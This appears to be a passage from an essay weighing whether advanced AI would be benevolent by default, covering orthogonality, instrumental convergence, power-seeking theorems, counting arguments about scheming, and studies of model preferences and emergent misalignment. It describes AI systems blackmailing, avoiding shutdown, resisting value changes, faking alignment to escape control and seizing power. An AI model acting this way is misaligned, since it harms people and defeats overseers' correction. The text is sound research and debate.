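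Heylighen expects good behaviour to take effort. He imagines a model that tries to save its user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. To prevent this, he wants developers to train models to refuse unethical steps, give them written principles and hire experts to look for weaknesses. If these measures are necessary, any good values that models acquire without them are at most a helpful starting point, which falls short of benevolence by default.

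### Would moral rules evolve again?

A machine that inherited no values from us might still develop some if it had to live with other agents. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) considers this possibility and compares it to convergent evolution, which gave sharks and dolphins similar shapes. Any intelligent social beings might arrive at similar moral rules because they all have to cooperate. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since a group without such a rule would probably not last.

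This argument doesn't depend on moral realism or human teachers, and it resembles Dewey's reply to T. H. Huxley that the fittest person may be a cooperative one. Sekatskaya adds the condition that the agents live in a society "where cooperation remains mutually beneficial". This condition matters because a rule against killing members of one's own group protects only those members. Humans have had such rules for as long as anyone knows and still slaughter cattle.

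Sekatskaya also acknowledges that an AI able to rewrite itself could delete its moral feelings once they became inconvenient. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse the pill, even for a large reward. An AI that sincerely cared about people would refuse to delete its moral feelings for the same reason.

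That seems right, but it explains only how an agent keeps the values it has. An AI that cared only about paperclips would also refuse a compassion pill. Sekatskaya's argument therefore depends on the AI having good values before it can change them. She thinks present methods work against this, because AI systems will treat values imposed under threat of retraining as constraints to escape. She expects these methods to end in deception and a hostile takeover unless people give advanced AI systems legal rights and bargain with them. So she thinks good values could evolve naturally, but she doesn't expect them to appear by default.

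### Intelligence and cooperation in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports experiments using several games with 792 participants in all, most of whom had never studied game theory. In the main experiment, students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later. The researchers had put higher and lower scorers in separate groups without telling them.

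Pairs within each group then played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player privately chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points, and if both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again, so a pair played four rounds on average. When a game ended, everyone got a new partner.

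Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the high-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the lower-scoring group. Much of the difference arose because lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points immediately but lost them more later.

Some arithmetic shows why cooperation pays. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect, and will then defect for the rest of the game. Your expected earnings are

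always cooperate: 48 × 4 = 192

always defect: 50 + (25 × 3) = 125

Cooperating loses you 13 points in the first round if your partner defects from the start, but gains you 67 if your partner is cooperative. If those are the only two kinds of partner, cooperating is worth the risk as long as there is at least a 16 per cent chance (13 ÷ 80) that yours is cooperative.

The researchers also ran a version with only a 50 per cent chance of another round, so a pair played two rounds on average. Cooperating with a willing partner then earns 96 points and defecting earns 75. The gain from cooperating falls to 21 points, and the necessary chance of meeting a willing partner rises to 38 per cent (13 ÷ 34). Cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The researchers wrote that the higher scorers were "not unconditional cooperators".

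They did not seem to be kinder either. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice. They also cooperated about equally well in a game where betraying a partner brings no gain even in the short run. So the higher scorers' advantage was mainly that they could follow a profitable plan and resist a small temptation. This is good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperation benefits them, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation when it doesn't.

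### When the players are unequal

The groups in that experiment contained people of similar ability, whereas a superintelligence would deal with people far less capable than itself. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by ability with mixed ones, using 214 participants in Heidelberg and the same payoffs. Mixing helped the lower scorers. In roughly the first half of the sessions, lower scorers in separate groups cooperated about 22 per cent less often than the mixed groups and earned about 5.6 points less per round.

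The higher scorers did slightly worse in mixed groups and became less likely to return to cooperation after a partner had defected. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of mistakes in mixed groups, which means that players lose more by forgiving.

Players in these experiments did not know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) told some of their players. They recruited 430 people, of whom 100 played the prisoner's dilemma. When players could see that they had scored higher than their partner, they were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation, a fall of almost 80 per cent in the odds. The bigger the gap in scores, the less willing they were to cooperate.

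In another of their games, two players have to agree on one of two outcomes. Either outcome gives one player 48 points and the other 25, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Higher scorers who knew they had scored higher pushed more often for the outcome they preferred. When the researchers reduced the smaller prize from 25 points to 12, this behaviour disappeared. They suspect that the lower scorers had become less willing to give in, which made pushing pointless. If so, the lower scorers were protected by their ability to refuse rather than by the higher scorers' intelligence.

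Even these players were equals in the ways that matter most, because they faced the same payoffs and anyone could punish a defector by defecting in the next round. If one player had to cooperate whatever the other did, the stronger player in the four-round game would earn 50 × 4 = 200 points by always defecting and 192 by always cooperating, and a more intelligent player would see sooner that defecting earns more points.

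Cooperation also requires a long enough shared future. An agent that expects to need its partner for five more years has a reason to cooperate for about five years, and a more far-sighted agent will be better at waiting until that need ends. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would find humans more valuable as partners "than as peons or fodder". This may be true while humans have something to offer. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, when farmers still needed them, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them.

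### From the noosphere to the technium

Some writers expect the development of technology as a whole to lead to goodness, but say little about any individual machine. Many of their ideas go back to Teilhard, who thought that matter was becoming more conscious and that human minds were converging on God.

Julian Huxley admired Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, but he did not share its theology. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" he wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself in human beings, and that the human species could "transcend itself" if it wished. He believed evolution had a direction, in that it had repeatedly produced animals with more control over their surroundings. But he had written in 1942 that "purposes in life are made, not found". He thought humanity was now in charge of evolution and would have to choose a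 good future and work for it.

The American journalist Robert Wright offered a mechanism in *Nonzero* (2000). A situation is non-zero-sum if the players' gains and losses need not cancel out, so that all can win or all can lose. For example, Shoshone families in North America ate better by hunting rabbits together, using nets too big for one family to manage. Wright argued that new technologies, from writing to the telephone, let more people gain from one another, and that societies which used these opportunities spread. In his view, this has moved history towards larger and more complex societies.

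Wright connected this to morality by arguing that people who depend on strangers have a self-interested reason to care what happens to them. He has joked that one reason not to bomb the Japanese is that they built his minivan. He did not think a good outcome was certain, because with modern weapons everyone could also lose together. His account has the same limit as the laboratory games, since it gives people no reason to respect those they don't need.

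Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, made the strongest claim for technology itself in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He called the whole system of human technology the "technium" and argued that it continues biological evolution's trends towards greater complexity, diversity, specialisation and sentience. Like Conway Morris, he relied on convergence. If several people invent the same thing independently, it was probably going to appear anyway. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876.

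Simultaneous inventions show that some technologies are hard to prevent once people have the necessary parts and knowledge, but they don't show that those technologies are good. Poison gas was probably as inevitable as the telephone. Kelly argued separately that technology is good on balance. He admitted that it causes nearly as much harm as benefit, but thought that it always adds choices. A person with a hammer can build a house or kill someone, and Kelly counted having that choice as a small good in itself. He thought this tips the balance slightly towards good, and that the small surplus compounds over centuries.

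But a new choice for one person can be a danger to everyone else. Suppose a technology lets each of a million people cause a catastrophe, and each has one chance in a million of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A million people have gained a choice, and nearly all of them will use it well, but the result is still probably a disaster.

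### Following the universe

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, treats the direction of history as a guide to what people should do. Its founders include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Their early statement of principles draws on the idea that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. Life does this better than rocks, and technological civilisations do it better than other life. The founders said the movement aimed to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process, and that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

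On that view, machines could replace humans without anything having gone wrong, so the movement doesn't promise that a superintelligence would be kind to people. It calls the outcome good because the outcome continues the trend. This repeats Spencer's step from describing what evolution does to calling it beneficial. A forest fire also captures energy and uses it up quickly, but people don't consider it good for that reason. Some of the movement's supporters have more ordinary reasons, such as cheaper goods and better medicine, which don't depend on the universe having a purpose.

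Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more careful case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. He concluded that AI or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us, and he encouraged people to think of these successors as something like children and take pride in them. His argument leaves open whether the successors will use their power well.

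Heylighen is more optimistic about the relationship between people and machines. He expects them to form a "Global Brain", a nervous system for the planet in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The idea is close to Teilhard's noosphere, but Heylighen gives it a Darwinian explanation. He says technologies spread when they satisfy their users, so technological evolution should favour machines that help people. But a product can also spread by satisfying one desire while frustrating others, as cigarettes and slot machines do, or by helping its owner while harming somebody else.

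### Complexity with nobody to enjoy it

Bostrom argued against this kind of optimism in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He accepted for the sake of argument that evolution had so far produced more complex and more valuable forms of life. But he argued that this could have been luck, and that only a lucky world would contain anyone to notice. Whatever the explanation, competition might keep producing complexity while removing what makes life worth living.

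Bostrom imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can hand over mental tasks to specialised programs. A mind might first pay programs to do its arithmetic, and later its planning and conversation. If the programs did everything more cheaply than a conscious mind could, the minds that handed over the most would outcompete the others. The result might be an economy more complex than any in history, with no conscious beings in it.

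Bostrom also considered a future in which the workers remained conscious but did nothing except work. Humour, music, play and love take time and energy. They may have evolved partly because they helped our ancestors to impress mates and allies, and that advantage could disappear if employers and partners had easier ways to judge quality, such as a certificate. Anyone who still spent time on these activities would then lose out to those who didn't. Bostrom thought preventing this might require worldwide coordination to change what competition rewards.

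These are imagined futures, and Bostrom did not estimate how likely they are. They still show that a trend towards complexity and intelligence could continue without any improvement, so anyone who predicts improvement needs a further reason.

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), the American AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition is likely to push AI in a bad direction. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It can work on AI systems because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and companies copy what succeeds.

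Suppose one type of system wins customers by cutting corners on safety, and each generation of it leaves 20 per cent more copies than its rivals do. If it begins as 1 per cent of all systems, its share after *n* generations is

1.2ⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + 99)

which passes a half after 26 generations. Nobody has to want this result. Each company may prefer safer systems and still feel that it can't afford to fall behind, so it gives its AI more independence and less supervision than it would like. Hendrycks expected such pressure to favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

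He also thought that the usual sources of cooperation might not protect us. Humans help those who can help them in return, but advanced AI systems might get very little from humans and a great deal from one another. They could therefore treat each other well and cooperate fully while still excluding us.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that AI development looks more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Wolves had to compete for food, while breeders chose dogs partly for being friendly and obedient. If people decide which AI systems to copy, they can choose docile ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems which reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

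Their comparison is a fair reply to the claim that selection always produces selfishness. But breeders get the traits they select for, along with some they never wanted. They gave bulldogs flat faces because buyers liked them, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Other breeders produced dogs that would fight by selecting for fighting.

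## The claim that intelligence brings no particular values

Breeders can select dogs for friendliness or for fighting, and either kind of dog can be clever. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a far more general claim about minds, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could want for its own sake. Dung supports the thesis by answering moral realists, but there are also independent arguments for it.

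### One planner, many goals

Bostrom thinks a planner can become very good at predicting what its actions would lead to, whatever its goal is. It uses these predictions to pick the action that best serves its goal. A different goal changes which action it picks, but not the kind of predictions it has to make. A satnav, for example, finds the fastest route to a hospital as readily as the fastest route to a bank that its owner intends to rob.

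Bostrom suspects that people resist this idea because they judge all minds by human ones. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist, even though the two people seem enormously different. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which the covers of old science fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, presumably because the artists never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

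Bostrom also answers the argument from moral truth. He says the thesis could hold even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves. The planner might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. It might lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts, or its mind might contain nothing like human beliefs and desires. These replies show how the thesis could be true despite the objection, but they don't show that anyone could build such a planner.

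Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to describe how someone could build superintelligent agents with different final goals. Suppose engineers have an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to produce paperclips. This AI generates possible actions, uses the oracle to predict the result of each, and takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent agent with paperclips as its final goal. If the engineers instead connect the oracle to an AI whose goal is to cure malaria, the combined agent has that goal.

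Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why either the human-level AI with strange goals or the oracle couldn't exist. Such AIs seem possible because some humans have strange goals, and Armstrong's examples range from saints to people who eat parts of themselves. If oracles are impossible, a machine could predict consequences brilliantly while it had certain goals but would lose that ability when its goals changed. A benevolent oracle might refuse to help the paperclip maker, but the thesis would be false only if every possible oracle refused, and nobody has given a reason to expect that.

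Armstrong also considers the claim that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. If so, designers would always fail to prevent this, even if they knew about the tendency and did everything they could to stop it. He quotes an online commenter who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong admits he hasn't proved the thesis for machines people could really build, but he has made it hard to believe that intelligence guarantees good values.

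### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it can't by itself be used to predict what machines people will build. Armstrong says its relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals. Particular teams will build the first machines by particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals.

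Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copy a human brain in software, it may inherit that person's motives. Even if nobody knows its final goals, it may be possible to predict some of the means it would pursue, because the same means are useful for many different goals (instrumental convergence). Bostrom also says that a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This forecast about engineering doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

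So anyone who predicts danger needs a further argument, either that instrumental convergence would make even harmless-sounding goals dangerous, or that good goals are such a small fraction of possible goals that a machine is unlikely to acquire one.

### Different goals and the same means

An agent whose goal is to calculate pi will produce more digits if nobody switches it off, and more still if it acquires more computers. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it also has a reason to keep its goal. Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons.

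Even a modest goal might not limit such an agent. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had no better use for them.

Bostrom allows that some agents might not seek more intelligence or resources. The larva of a sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Intelligence is useful for many purposes, but an animal that will never move again may do better to save the energy it requires. An agent might also leave resources alone because its rivals already control them.

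Instrumental convergence is itself a claim about where intelligent agents end up. It resembles Conway Morris's argument that unrelated lineages keep evolving the same solutions. Like anyone who predicts a direction, supporters of instrumental convergence need to give a mechanism and evidence of how often it works. Their mechanism is much clearer than any that supporters of orthogenesis found, since it is easy to see why an agent that plans would want resources. It is harder to know how far real agents would go to get them.

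Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much follows from the mechanism alone. He imagines an agent that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Its preferences are unknown, and every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

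Tarsney proves that if one situation lets the agent do everything it could do in another, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more options. If that situation expands the agent's range of options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. This gives most agents a reason to survive, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever result its death would have had.

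But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. His proof works like a raffle. Suppose a raffle will send you to one of ten places, with one ticket for each place, and you may either remove one ticket or add two more for a place of your choice. Your chance of a good holiday depends on your tastes:

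| Your tastes | Remove one ticket | Add two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| You would enjoy every place except one | 9/9 = 100% | 11/12 ≈ 92% |
| You would enjoy only one place | 1/9 ≈ 11% | 3/12 = 25% |

Neither option gives you more power in general, so nobody could predict your choice without knowing something about what you like.

The prediction is more useful, in Tarsney's view, for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost anything. Even this agent has to consider what it might lose. Suppose it would value its future at 0.9 if it seized power and at 0 if it tried and failed. If *p* is the chance of failure, trying is worth

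0.9 × (1 − p)

An agent whose future is worth 0.6 without more power should try to seize power whenever *p* is below a third, but one whose future is already worth 0.89 should try only when *p* is below about 1 per cent. An agent that already gets most of what it wants, or that faces strong rivals, may therefore have little reason to seize power.

One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all happily accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and they would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", but he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

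### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict a catastrophe, an argument has to show that many AI systems would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He thinks the leading arguments fall well short of this.

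Some of these arguments begin with mistakes in training. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad replies that a machine able to carry out this plan would probably understand instructions better than that. He put the plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

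Dung's distinction between understanding morality and caring about it applies here, because a good answer mainly shows that the model understands morality. The bank example has a similar weakness. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and the dispute is about whether a machine would have any such values. But Thorstad is right that a flaw in a machine's values need not be catastrophic. For example, a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be flawed, but nobody would need to fear it.

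Other arguments are mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. In a simplified case, a far-sighted agent can either let people switch it off for good or go to any of nine other states and stay there. If the ten rewards are shuffled at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the highest one falls on a state other than being switched off, in which case the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

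In reply, Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland contains 90 states and nine others remain, the highest reward lies in Dreamland 90 times out of 99. The same reasoning then predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland. Either that prediction is right and designers can easily remove the danger, or it is wrong and counting states is a poor way to find out what an agent wants.

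Thorstad objects to the counting because agents learn their values, which aren't then rearranged at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him any more likely to harm her.

Tarsney, partly answering Thorstad's earlier work, argues that exact probabilities matter less than they seem to. Even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof before taking precautions, but the theorems don't establish that probability, or any other, for real systems.

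### Counting possible minds

The other argument for expecting danger is that good goals are rare. If most possible goals leave no room for human beings, a superintelligence will probably have one of those goals.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this kind of reasoning with a favourite creationist argument that useful proteins couldn't have evolved. A protein of 100 amino acids could have any of 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and hardly any of them would do anything useful. But natural selection can preserve one small improvement after another instead of drawing whole proteins at random, so the rarity of useful proteins doesn't show how likely they were to evolve.

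The essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* adds that "most" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. Its example is a random line drawn across a circle from edge to edge. The chance that this line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line.

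A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of measuring the possibilities. The essay's author answered that legs would be rare too. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet most animals that intelligent have evolved them. Counting the alternatives therefore isn't enough to determine whether training will produce friendly machines, though the example doesn't show that training will do so as reliably as evolution produced legs.

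Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of the argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can escape their control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed this version in a report on scheming. According to this argument, training should usually produce a schemer, because schemers could have a wide range of goals and still do well in training, while other systems would need quite specific ones.

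Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Researchers trained the network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly every rule that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers to the rest, so by the same argument the network should have failed on new sums. But it learned a rule that worked on those too.

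Some critics replied that networks do this reliably only because researchers spent years finding methods that work, and nobody yet has such a record with scheming. Their warning against complacency is fair, but they also concede that the training method matters more than the number of possible results. Evolution is similar, since a population that has to wait for new mutations often gets the one that arises most frequently, however many others are possible.

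Carlsmith prefers a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think their parody defeats this argument too, but that claim seems too strong. As the commenter on the other essay pointed out, a growing mole is a good reason to see a doctor, even though only an examination will show whether it is cancer.

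Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained networks contain a separate goal that someone could swap for another, as in Armstrong's design. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people then describe the whole pattern as a goal. A planner that could serve any goal would have to store a great deal of information useless for its present task. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce a machine like Armstrong's, though it doesn't count against his claim that such a machine could exist.

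### Human evolution as a model of training

Yudkowsky's best-known reason for expecting training to go wrong is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people want ice cream, and many use contraception. Developers who train an AI to behave well may likewise get a machine that wants something else. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for relying on this analogy in place of evidence.

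Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up how a brain learns but contains very little of what a person learns. Pope compares the genome to the code that runs an AI's training, and what a person learns to the AI's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts the weights directly, whereas evolution can influence a person's values only through how the brain learns.

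Modern ice-cream eaters are new learners, not ancient hunters who went astray when their surroundings changed. Their brains find sugar and fat rewarding, so when they tried ice cream, they wanted more. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admits this isn't easy.

Pope is right about the difference, and it makes evolution a poor guide to how a trained AI will behave in new surroundings. But even the ancient hunters wanted food and sex, not descendants as such. Pope argues that evolution could not make them care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values during its training. That should help, but if people reward the answers they like best, they may still teach the AI to flatter them. Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another,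 but not how often this will happen in training.

Pope also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the range of minds to expect. Yudkowsky compares human beings to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. He thinks the space of other possible minds is vast. Pope replies that the minds people could soon build occupy only a tiny part of that space, because few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human writing.

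He adds that training instils some goals more easily than others. Developers have many examples of people being helpful, but none of anyone spending a lifetime copying a strawberry cell by cell. If Pope is right, a superintelligence may be able to have almost any goal, but the goals that training produces most easily are fairly human.

### Distrust of nature and of intelligence

Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, describes an attitude he finds throughout Yudkowsky's writing, which he calls "deep atheism". Like an ordinary atheist, a deep atheist doesn't believe that a good God made the world, but also refuses to assume that nature, or intelligence by itself, tends towards good.

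The argument that nature isn't benevolent has been familiar since Darwin's time. Some wasp larvae eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. Yudkowsky ridicules biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. In his account, when a researcher bred beetles for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked for this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites and didn't find it. Carlsmith's deep atheist sees intelligence as a more organised and powerful form of nature that can work out how to reach a goal but can't supply one.

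This attitude rules out both Spencer's faith in evolution and benevolence by default. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind it with a box of sand. If "good" means a sandcastle, shaking the box will almost never produce anything good. Yudkowsky thinks valuable futures are similarly rare. But if "good" means only that nobody suffers, almost every arrangement of the sand is good. So how pessimistic a person should be before seeing any evidence depends on what they value.

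Evidence can also overturn that first guess quickly. Carlsmith points out that most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but he has a car. People can likewise examine a parent, an institution or a machine and find good reasons to trust it, and constant vigilance has drawbacks too. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) sets a more hopeful attitude, "optimistic cosmism", beside Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky trusts human values and wants them to shape the future. On Yudkowsky's own account, those values came from the same indifferent nature that produced the wasps. Nature shaped humans in particular surroundings, and they came to care about love and friendship as well as power.

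## What present AI systems show about capability and values

Language models, too, developed their habits in particular environments, and researchers can measure those habits. If good values come with intelligence, more capable models should behave better even when nobody has trained them to.

The models that most people use can't show whether greater intelligence by itself leads to better values. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest before they sell it, and they keep changing that training as they make models more capable. If this year's model lies less than last year's, the reason may be its greater intelligence or the changes in its training.

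Developers also choose which models to release. Suppose a company trains several versions of a model, each with a rate of cheating that could fall anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent, and sells the version that cheats least. With *n* versions to choose from, the average rate of cheating in the released model is

50 ÷ (n + 1) per cent

That is 25 per cent with one version, 10 per cent with four and 5 per cent with nine. If the company could afford more versions every year, its products would seem to grow steadily more honest, even though the typical version had not improved.

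A fair test of how capability affects values would compare the behavior of increasingly capable models that had not been taught how to behave. Developers seldom publish such comparisons for their strongest models, but some studies come close.

### Before anyone teaches a model to behave

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, but even this training teaches it a good deal about morality. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave language models some further training on short moral scenarios, then tested them on thousands of similar ones. They found that larger models generally predicted people's judgements better.

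But larger base models did not behave better in every way. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Larger models usually gave fewer true answers than smaller models of the same type. They had learned more of what people write, including the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The test probably exaggerated the effect, because the researchers chose many questions that a large model had got wrong, and small models avoided some errors by answering with nonsense.

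The following year Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short description of a user and asked for an opinion on a disputed question. Larger models more often gave the opinion that such a user would probably hold. Base models did this too, so later training can't be the only cause.

These models were much weaker than today's, and perhaps values improve only above some level of ability. But a simpler explanation for all three results is that a larger base model imitates people better, including their moral judgements, mistakes and flattery.

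### Preferences that grow more alike

More capable models also have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

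They then looked for contradictions in the models' preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has circular preferences. If a model chose by tossing a coin, its three comparisons among three outcomes could turn out in eight equally likely ways, and two of the eight, or 25 per cent, would be circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models named the option that their other choices had ranked highest. This is evidence that the preferences have some influence outside the questionnaire, but not that they are good, since Gibbard's Caligula is perfectly consistent too.

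As models became more capable, their preferences became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because developers train their models on much of the same text. If so, more capable models would agree more closely because they learn that text more accurately, whether or not it is right. A moral realist might hope instead that the models agree because they are discovering the same truths.

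Some of the preferences they found are hard to regard as moral discoveries. To compare the value a model placed on lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

value of N lives = a × ln N + b

and then worked out how many lives in one country had the same value as a given number in another. By this measure GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues call such biases morally concerning, and note that the same model may deny them if someone asks directly.

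The curve's shape is also odd, because increasing the number of people saved from one to two adds as much value as increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 (ln 2 − ln 1 = ln 2,000 − ln 1,000). Human donors are known to be insensitive to large numbers too, so the models may have learned this from people.

Other changes that came with greater capability are harder to judge. More capable models were generally more averse to an AI gaining power by physical force, with a few exceptions. This is the study's best evidence for optimism, but many of the models had already been trained as assistants, which may have produced the aversion. More capable models were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which would make bad values harder to correct as well as protecting good ones.

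A model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that behaviour depends heavily on context, and that simple dilemmas are too unrealistic to predict what a model will do in real use. This is a fair objection to the figures about lives, because the study behind them did not test whether GPT-4o gives Americans worse medical advice.

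Mazeika and colleagues also showed that deliberate training could change these preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data and trained a model to match the assembly's choices. The model's political bias fell, even in scenarios that the training had not covered.

### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also change a model's values when nobody intends it to. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It suggested that AI should enslave humans and gave some users dangerous advice. On eight selected questions it gave answers of this kind about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

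A model trained on the same insecure code did not become malicious if the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So the first model had apparently learned from the deception, and had generalised from a programmer who secretly harms users to a character who is malicious in other ways.

Optimists like this result because it suggests that good traits are connected inside a language model. If secure code, honest advice and goodwill towards people go together, a developer who teaches a model some of them may not need to teach it the others. Even Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, for roughly this reason. The result also fits Heylighen's argument that models absorb human values along with human knowledge.

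Pessimists point out that training on a few thousand examples undid much of an expensive effort to make the model safe. The researchers had not expected this result, and a developer could accidentally do the same with carelessly chosen training data.

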